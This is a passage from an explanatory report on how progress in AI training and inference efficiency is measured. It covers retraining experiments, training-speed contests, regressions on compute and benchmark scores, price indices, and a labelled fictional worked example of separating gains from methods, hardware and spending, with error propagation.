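The team found a second scale-dependent innovation without training any models. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, which is known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model.

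Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They worked out the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and then how much less compute the Chinchilla rule needs for the same loss. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ operations, almost nothing at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 9.4 at 2 × 10²³.

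The two rules nearly agree over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and the older one became very inefficient only when developers applied it to much bigger models. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is right, so it measures how much efficiency is lost by departing from the formula and does not test the formula.

### How much depends on extrapolation

In the revised version of the paper, the total gain over an LSTM reaches 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The changes from LSTMs to transformers and from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's account for 88% of that gain on a log scale. Together, these two changes contribute a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

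Nobody has measured a gain anywhere near 3,360. The last row of the gain table describes a transformer trained with 10²² operations. An LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, hundreds of millions of times more than the roughly 10¹⁷ used in the experiment's largest LSTM runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a heroic extrapolation and points out that the gain's dependence on scale may itself change with scale.

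A small error in the LSTM's exponent would have a large effect over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents, which is only 0.026, by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent. The narrower range is fairer because the wider one includes curves that no longer fit the measured runs, but even the narrower range spans a factor of 74. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the 88% share is more reliable than the total gain of 3,360.

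The LSTM's fitted exponent has a 95% margin of only about 0.001. A bigger worry is whether the LSTMs were as good as they could have been. The team started from settings that had worked well for LSTMs before 2017, but removing one of them, dropout, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which helps when there is little text but not when there is plenty. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and comparable work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

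Earlier experiments give mixed support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs when modelling speech. Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared several designs, including one that combined LSTM and transformer parts, and found that loss fell in much the same way as data increased.

The paper's first version gave a larger total for 2023, 6,930-fold, and a total of 21,400-fold for 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses that version to compare progress with growing and fixed compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so a researcher who started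 with a transformer and never got more compute would have seen very little progress.

Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much gains depend on scale. They assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both find that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

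If the gain does stay at two, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. This is an example of how measured progress depends on the reference method, as mentioned earlier.

### Changing the training data as well

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments don't measure the gains from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that does. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every recipe on every dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the newest contained pages that a trained classifier had selected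 as useful.

The experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests rather than on loss, because some text is harder to predict than other text. With budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations, they found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes.

Multiplying those two gives 44, but the article reports that changing both at once gained 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is only about a third of the product, so the separate gains again overstate the combined gain. This is a little surprising, because the experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They base that on test scores at one compute level, where adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute. Each improvement may also save less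 compute at the smaller budgets where the newest recipe and data together match the oldest.

The small gain from recipes is consistent with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to transformers. All seven recipes used transformers, and the experimenters chose the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination, as the Chinchilla rule tries to do. The experiment therefore excludes both of the scale-dependent changes that account for most of the larger gain.

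The choice of tests also affects the 12-fold figure. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based dataset. The experimenters think this is because the tests are ordinary English questions, and much of the Pile is little help in answering them. Models trained on the Pile might have done better than the others on a coding test.

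### Contests on a fixed machine

A public contest can bring a strong effort to every method, which a single research team often cannot. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a competition that compares training algorithms by how long they take on the same hardware. Each task has a dataset, a target score and a maximum running time. The tasks include image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

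*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the competition, reports that the organisers combined a fixed set of tasks with randomly drawn held-out variants. An algorithm that suits only the known tasks should do worse on the variants. Entrants choose between two sets of rules. One allows outside tuning of settings such as the learning rate, and the other requires the algorithm to tune itself but gives it more time. These rules address the problem Gundlach and colleagues found in the literature, that a new method may look good because its inventors spent more effort tuning it.

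The NanoGPT speedrun is simpler. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss below 3.28 on a web-text dataset called FineWeb, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest program holds the record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records:

| Record | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Starting program |
| 2 | 31.4 | Learning rate and rotary encoding |
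| 3 | 24.9 | A new optimiser, Muon |
| 4 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | 15.2 | Network design |
| 6 | 13.1 | Muon's extra work shared among the chips |
| 7 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software |
| 8 | 10.8 | Network design |
| 9 | 8.2 | Network design and optimiser settings |
| 10 | 7.8 | Less precise numbers in part of the calculation |

By February 2026 the record had fallen to 96.8 seconds, and *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI research system of the same name cut it to 95.2 seconds. The total speed-up is about 28-fold on the same hardware.

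That is a true software gain, but it is not directly comparable with Hernandez and Brown's 44, because they counted operations and the speedrun measures time. A program can run faster by doing less arithmetic or by leaving the chips idle less often. Among the first ten records, sharing Muon's work, upgrading PyTorch and using less precise numbers mainly reduced idle time. Together they made training 1.33 times faster, about 16% of the 5.8-fold gain on a log scale. Aster's improvement was largely of this kind too, since it came mostly from moving data through the chip's memory more efficiently. Some of these savings may disappear on a different chip, just as a chess engine's advantage on CCRL can depend on the processor instructions available.

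Other contests let the hardware change as well. DAWNBench recorded the cost of training an image classifier to the same 92.9% accuracy that Hernandez and Brown used. Its entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the operations needed to reach that target fell only tenfold. Even if the entrants had achieved that full reduction, a factor of 18 would remain to be explained by faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

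MLPerf, a later industry benchmark, also measures how long it takes to train a model to a set target on machines that the entrants choose, so its records combine hardware and software progress. To isolate the software progress, an analyst could compare entries that used the same number of the same chips in two different rounds, provided that the task and target had not changed. The same kind of comparison is possible in chess because SSDF names the machine.

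### Why small runs can mislead

A contest with a fixed target is fair, but it tests each idea at only one scale. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a 95-second speedrun uses somewhat less than 10¹⁸ operations. The largest language models use millions of times more.

Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, a gain of 0.5, but its exponent is 1.2 times as large. It would lose the speedrun badly, so entrants would have had good reason to discard it. Yet by the formula above, it would match the old design at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and reach a gain of 8 at 10²⁴.

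Small-scale tests can also overstate gains. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Data filtering may be one of them. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* offers the plausible explanation that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb it and needs more text. If so, the 12-fold gain from data would be smaller for the largest models.

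Some improvements produce no measurable gain in a small run because the problem they solve does not occur there. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on network design has aimed to prevent this. If an old method fails outright at 10²⁴ operations, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is undefined, because no amount of extra compute would make the old method match it.

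Reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, may be another such case. A model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so Forethought thinks the technique probably works very poorly below some model size. However, Forethought knows of no experiment that measures the gain at different scales.

Methods developed in small contests can still help train much larger models. Muon cut the speedrun from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 when it first appeared, and the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger language model, later used it for training. Gundlach and colleagues cite scaling studies in which Muon barely changed the scaling exponent, which would explain why its advantage carried over. An experimenter can test for this by repeating a small experiment at three or four sizes to see whether the gain stays constant.

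## Estimating the split from published scores, compute and prices

Outsiders cannot rerun the training of most leading language models, because the developers keep their code and data private and a single run can cost millions of dollars. But outsiders do have benchmark scores, release dates, posted prices and, for many models, a rough estimate of training compute. In place of experiments, an analyst can fit an equation to these figures to estimate how much of the progress came from better methods, as in the historical estimates for chess.

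### The regression

The usual equation is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute. The remainder, b, represents the quality of its methods and should rise over time if methods improve.

Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. A model trained with last year's methods and compute F₁ matches one trained with this year's methods and compute F₂ if

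k ln(F₁) + b = k ln(F₂) + b + Δb

F₁/F₂ = e^(Δb/k)

With Δb at 0.3 and k at 0.2, last year's methods need 4.5 times as much compute. If k is 0.1, they need 20 times as much, because extra compute then raises the score less. A modest error in k therefore causes a large error in the estimate, as an error in the value of a doubling did in chess.

The equation also assumes that k is the same for old and new methods, so that the saving is equal at every scale. The retraining experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that the saving varies with scale.

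### An earlier estimate from published losses

The 2024 language-model study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, used a more detailed version of this method. It measured performance by loss on a few standard collections of text, since few tests had lasted from 2012 to 2023. About 231 models had published enough information to use. Leaving aside some constants specific to each collection, the equation was

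loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−ht)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The two exponential terms represent better methods. They lower the loss each year even if N and D stay the same, as though the model had more parameters and more data than it really has. These "effective" parameters double every (α/g) × ln 2 years, and the effective data every (β/h) × ln 2 years.

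Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each took 16 months to double, effective compute would double every 8 months. The 8-month estimate had a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

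Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation. Versions in which the exponents α and β could change explained 88 to 91%, so the data hardly help to distinguish savings that are equal at every scale from savings that grow with scale. The study also covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

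### Twelve models behind one number

A newer estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, applies the simpler regression to the capability scale they built from 38 benchmarks. Its main difficulty is that compute rises with release date. Suppose that each year compute grew exactly 4.1-fold and capability rose exactly 0.55 units. A k of 0.2 with methods improving 3.8-fold a year would fit perfectly, but so would a k of 0.12 with methods improving 24-fold a year, or a k of 0.39 with no improvement in methods.

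To choose between such answers, an analyst needs models that differ in compute but not in method. Developers sometimes release a family of models in several sizes, all trained with the same algorithms and data. Differences in capability within a family should come from compute, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data on three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so each doubling of compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

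For each of the other models, b is its capability minus k × ln(F). Among the models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Using one family at a time gives very different answers:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain if compute grows 4.1-fold | Sum of the two gains | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) |
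|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The full range of 1 to 50 comes from the lowest and highest ends of these intervals. Each of the three rows adds up to roughly 0.55 units a year, the rate at which the best models improved, so the overall trend can't be used to choose between the families' values of k. Most of the upper part of the range comes from LLaMA 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of its low k but had no strong reason to leave it out.

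A model family might give too low a k if its developer trains every size on the same text. All the extra compute then goes into parameters, rather than into both parameters and data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the larger models gain less than they could have. As a result, the regression attributes to better methods some of the progress that came from compute.

The choice of analysis affects the estimated yearly saving about as much as the choice of family. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure, in all families, raises k to 0.22 and lowers the saving to 2.7-fold. That saving is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes some of the gain from methods. The regression on chess ratings by Thompson and colleagues had the same fault. Estimating k together with a steady yearly rise in b gives a 20-fold saving, but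 the fit must then separate two quantities that have mostly risen together.

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed 6-fold a year, the methods would account for 56% of the combined growth on a log scale. Their share would be zero if the cut were 1-fold, meaning no reduction, and 73% if it were 50-fold.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the paper estimates a yearly saving of 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how one averages.

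These figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve, at a given amount of compute, because of better methods. Measuring it requires estimating how older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. Catch-up progress roughly corresponds to Christiano's proposed chess match at the old level of play, and frontier progress to his match at the new level.

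Developers can catch up faster for reasons other than better training methods in the usual sense. The first developer to reach a level shows that it is possible, and others may learn how. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose one company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a leading model, and another uses 10²⁴ to train a small model that learns from the leading model's answers and performs equally well. Catch-up progress is tenfold, but a developer who had to train both models would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than for the leading model alone.

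Ho, Denain and colleagues left out known distilled models for this reason, since they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. The post's author argues that an estimate of catch-up should include distilled models, because developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. Both choices are suitable because the two estimates answer different questions. Leaving them out also made little difference to Ho, Denain and colleagues' main result, which fell from about 6-fold to 5-fold when they put distilled models back.

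The procedure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is simple. It takes capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For each threshold on the index, the author listed the models that reached it, kept those that used less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates:

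| Index score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |

The author gave each threshold a subjective weight and averaged the savings on a log scale, which gave an average saving of 57-fold. The median saving, which also includes three higher thresholds with only two models each, was 16-fold.

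The first figure depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45. Without that row, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The earliest model in the row is xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less estimated compute. No method improves that quickly, so the gap probably reflects an inefficient first model or a poor estimate of compute. Even without Grok 3, the slope for that threshold implies a saving of more than a thousandfold a year.

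The procedure is also biased towards large savings. It keeps only the models that used the least compute, so if Epoch AI's estimate of a model's compute is far too low, that model is likely to end up on the line. Early versions of the analysis gave rates around 200-fold because of a few such mistakes, which the author found and corrected. Since every model on a line must improve on the one before it, the procedure can also never show that efficiency stayed the same or fell.

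Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same procedure on their own scale and found savings of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. The post's author objects that the method they preferred has even less data, with only twelve models to determine k. A commenter on the post answered that the results vary widely with choices that should hardly matter, which is a stronger sign of trouble. The commenter has a point. With three models on a line, as at a score of 10, dropping one can change the yearly saving to anything from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold.

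Even so, most of the thresholds give at least 9-fold. When the author removed both Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. After also considering other studies, the author estimated a yearly saving of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Any such estimate also depends on the performance thresholds chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that older methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so better methods seem to matter less. At a hard target, better methods seem to account for almost all the progress, because an older method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

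### What else raises b

All these estimates credit better methods with any gains that the compute figures don't explain, including gains from better data. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be improvements in data quality, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Training aimed at particular tests also inflates the estimated saving. With k at 0.168, the 0.12-unit advantage that models had on publicly reported benchmarks, if it is real, equals a doubling of training compute. If developers gained that advantage within a single year, the estimated saving for that year would be twice the true one. An index made of recent tests adds to the overestimate, because developers of older models had no reason to train them for tasks such as using software tools.

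A third contribution comes from inference compute. The MIRI analysis scores each reasoning model at its highest effort setting but counts only the compute used to train it. It compares two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests. But it costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens before it answers. Part of the compute saved in training was therefore spent on inference instead, the trade-off that Jones measured in Hex. The analysis treats this as a small concern because the cost of a single task is usually low, but it matters for estimating how much computation better methods save overall.

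Some companies don't disclose their compute, which causes further error. Some of their models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it was left out because there was no good estimate of its compute. For other closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate the compute from indirect evidence. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the result wouldn't change, since it depends only on the change from year to year. But if the estimates were right for 2023 and only half the true value for 2025, the analyst would overstate the saving by a factor of √2 in each of the two years, and a reported 6-fold yearly saving would really be 4.2-fold.

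### What makes compute grow

The compute term in the regression also combines several causes. The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. The same quantity in money is

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Only the second factor is hardware progress. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, spending must grow about 3.2-fold a year (4.1/1.3), which is close to the factor of 2.9 left by the earlier comparison with Moore's law. On a log scale, better chips then contribute 19% of the growth in compute and extra spending 81%.

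When a developer rents its chips, the extra spending already includes longer training runs, because renting chips for twice as long costs twice as much. If, for example, runs became 1.2 times longer each year, the factor of 3.2 would divide into 1.2 for time and about 2.6 for spending more on chips at any one moment. Multiplying 1.3 × 3.2 × 1.2 to get 5.0 would count the longer runs twice. A developer that owns its chips pays little extra for a longer run beyond electricity, though it gives up other work the chips could have done, so its accounts would show a different split.

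The two equations can also give hardware different shares. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the first equation shows faster hardware, while the second shows only more spending.

### Removing chips and competition from prices

Prices provide evidence about inference compute, which the regressions on training compute leave out. If a task that cost $10 last year costs $2 now, the drop may be due to methods that need less computation, cheaper chips or smaller profit margins.

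Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider offered at the time. The prices came from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

so that β₂ shows how cost changes at a constant level of performance. Their main analysis used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12-fold on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified it also fell about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes no fall at all.

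To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then removed the fall in hardware prices:

| Yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
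| Open-weight models, after removing hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The last row is their estimate of algorithmic progress in inference, about 3-fold a year. On this evidence, smaller margins explain little of the fall in price for the science questions, but they account for a factor of 2.5 a year for mathematics.

The hardware correction is probably slightly too large. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues treated Rahman's 30% as a yearly fall in cost and multiplied by 0.7. But the title of Rahman's page describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost of a computation by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give estimates of 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold.

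The choice of models matters more. When the analysis included every open-weight model, not only those that had set a new record for score or cost, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell just 1.2-fold a year. After the hardware correction the factor was 0.85, which would mean that methods had become less efficient. The 3-fold estimate therefore describes the record-setting models, not the typical model. The paper suggests that developers optimise many models for other goals, such as speed.

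A price can also fall because the developer spent more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold, through distillation or by training a small model for unusually long. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' method would count all of that cut as algorithmic progress. Since developers can exchange one kind of compute for the other, the method's 3-fold rate and the similar estimates for pre-training don't confirm each other, although the 2026 paper treats their similarity as encouraging.

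The same price data show how much progress came from spending more per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues converted each score into log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). On the science questions, the log-odds rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when cost was held constant, so extra spending accounts for about half of the improvement. For mathematics, holding cost constant reduced the annual rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

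### Prices per token and per task

Most published price trends track the price per token and show much faster falls. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Newer models use more tokens, which explains part of the gap between those figures and the 5-fold to 12-fold falls above. If the price per token falls 40-fold but a model uses five times as many tokens to solve a problem, the cost falls only 8-fold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also covered a later period and many more models.

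More recently, Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI measured the cost of completing tasks. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and estimated that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Like the fall in token prices, this decline reflects cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins as well as better methods.

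### Chained indices

A long series of task costs needs some way to handle tasks that come and go. Testers drop the ones that every model can do and add harder ones. Suppose the cheapest way to complete each of three tasks costs:

| Task | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $1 | $0.20 | dropped |
| Medium | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| Hard | no model can do it | $50 | $10 |

The cost of every task fell fivefold each year, but the average cost of the tasks in use went from $5.50 to $17.40 and then to $5.20, ending almost where it started. A chained index compares only the tasks present in both of two neighbouring years and multiplies the yearly changes. The easy and medium tasks link 2024 to 2025, and the medium and hard tasks link 2025 to 2026, so costs fell 5 × 5, or 25-fold.

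Chaining has two weaknesses. An error in one link carries into every later year, as an error in the connecting games does on a chess rating list. The index also omits the change when a task first becomes possible, because there is no earlier price to compare. It therefore leaves out perhaps the most important change in the table, when the hard task went from impossible to $50 in 2025.

That second weakness is serious for AI prices because most improvement arrives in new models. Companies seldom change the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to measure how much of this improvement a chained index misses. An index that followed each model's own price per token fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

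Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to adjust prices for quality. It relates the logarithm of each price to the model's capability and to the month, which gives

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

where β is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability. Suppose one model with capability 1 costs $10, a second with capability 2 then enters at $10, and an extra unit of capability normally doubles the price. The average log price doesn't change, but average capability rises by 0.5. The index falls by 0.5 × ln 2, which is a 29% fall in price, although no company has cut a price. Zhu re-estimated β in overlapping 13-month windows and chained the latest monthly change from each, so that the value of capability could change over time.

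On this index, the price per token fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7, far below the estimates of 5-fold or more. Much of the difference arises because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest or most efficient ones. The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when important models entered, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

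The size of the fall also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that leaked questions might have affected six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32% in the version that treats capability estimates as exact. A hedonic index, like any regression that converts capability into compute, depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

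A change in the source of prices caused a different error in the paper's first version, from August 2026. That version took prices for August, the final month, from live web pages and all earlier prices from archives. The index dropped that month, although the median change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. Nearly all the individual listings had changed with the source. The November revision ends the series in July, which lowers the yearly fall from 52% to 40%.

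The revision also withdraws the first version's result for the price of a completed task. Three versions of that index now give these yearly changes:

| Method | Period | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

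The periods differ because an index with moving windows can't start until the first window is full. Even the direction of the change depends on which window is used, and every interval includes both a rise and a fall.

The main reason is a lack of token counts. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to assume the same number for every earlier month. These data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, so they can't confirm or contradict it. To build a reliable index of task costs, someone would need to rerun a set of tasks every month and record the token counts and prices.

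## A worked separation, and the data without which it fails

The following example combines the steps from the earlier sections, starting with two scores on different tests and ending with a compute-equivalent gain. Its models, scores and compute figures are fictional.

An old model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 50% on version 1 of a benchmark. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations scores 62% on version 2. Each version has 1,000 questions. How much of the improvement came from better methods?

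### From two scores to a gain

The first step is to put both scores on one scale. Three other models took both versions:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 31% | 1.21 |
| Q | 70% | 36% | 1.42 |
| R | 80% | 60% | 0.98 |

The average fall is 1.2 log-odds, the unit of the item response formula, so version 2 is 1.2 log-odds harder than version 1. The old model's 50% is 0 log-odds, and the new model's 62% is 0.49. On version 1, the new model would have reached 0.49 + 1.2 = 1.69 log-odds, or about 84%.

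The second step is to measure how much extra compute raises the score. The developer had also trained two smaller models with the old method. The one trained with 10²² operations scores 27% on version 1, and the one trained with 10²³ scores 38%. Together with the old model's 50%, these scores give a slope, k, of about 0.5 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute.

The new model had 100 times as much compute, or two tenfold increases, which explain 1.0 of the 1.69. Better methods explain the other 0.69. At 0.5 per tenfold increase, 0.69 is worth 1.38 tenfold increases, and 10^1.38 is 24. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 24-fold. In one formula,

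gain = 10^(G/k) / (F₂/F₁)

where G is the total improvement in log-odds and F₁ and F₂ are the two amounts of training compute. The old method would need about 2,400 times the old model's compute to match the new model, which used only 100 times as much.

Without the link between versions, the improvement would appear to be 0.49 log-odds, less than half of what the extra compute should have added. The new method would then seem to need ten times as much compute as the old one.

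Working in log-odds also avoids the problem of order that arose with the SAT solvers. On version 1, adding the compute first raises the score from 50% to 73%, and the new method then adds 11 percentage points. The method adds 17 points if it comes first. In log-odds, the method adds 0.69 in either order, but only because the formula assumes that the two effects are additive.

### Dividing the compute

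Suppose that operations per dollar rose fourfold between the two training runs and that the developer spent 25 times as much. (At 30% a year, a fourfold rise takes a little over five years.)

| Cause | Factor | Log-odds | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More operations per dollar | 4 | 0.30 | 18% |
| More spending | 25 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Better methods | 24 | 0.69 | 41% |

An analyst who counted all the extra compute as "hardware" would credit hardware with 59% instead of 18%. An error in the fourfold figure would change the split between chips and spending, but not the figure of 24.

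### How errors spread

The factor of 24 is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. Here is what happens when one input at a time is wrong:

| Input | Possible error | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope k, 0.5 | 0.1 either way | 6.6 | 168 |
| Link, 1.2 | 0.3 either way | 6 | 95 |
| The two models' scores | 0.18 either way, combined | 11 | 54 |
| New model's compute, 10²⁶ | a factor of 2 | 12 | 48 |

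None of these errors is extreme. Chance alone gives the two scores a combined 95% margin of 0.18 with 1,000 questions per version, and gives k a margin of about 0.09. The three models' estimates of the link differ by up to 0.44, so their average could easily be off by 0.3.

The slope k is the most damaging input to get wrong because it enters the calculation twice. A lower k attributes more of the improvement to methods, and it also makes each remaining unit of log-odds equivalent to more compute. The percentage split is less sensitive to k than the compute-equivalent gain is. Raising k from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the share due to methods from 53% to 29%, but it cuts the compute-equivalent gain by a factor of about 25.

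To combine the errors, statisticians often use the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation*, a genetics paper, writes it out for a ratio of two estimates. For G/k it gives

Var(G/k) = Var(G)/k² + G² Var(k)/k⁴ − 2G Cov(G, k)/k³

Var is the square of a standard error, and Cov measures whether errors in G and k tend to occur together, as they do here because the old model's score enters both. If that score was too high by chance, G comes out too small and k too large, and both errors lower the estimated gain. With the errors in the table, and treating compute as exact, the three terms are 0.127, 0.119 and 0.054, which gives a 95% range for the gain of about 2-fold to 280-fold.

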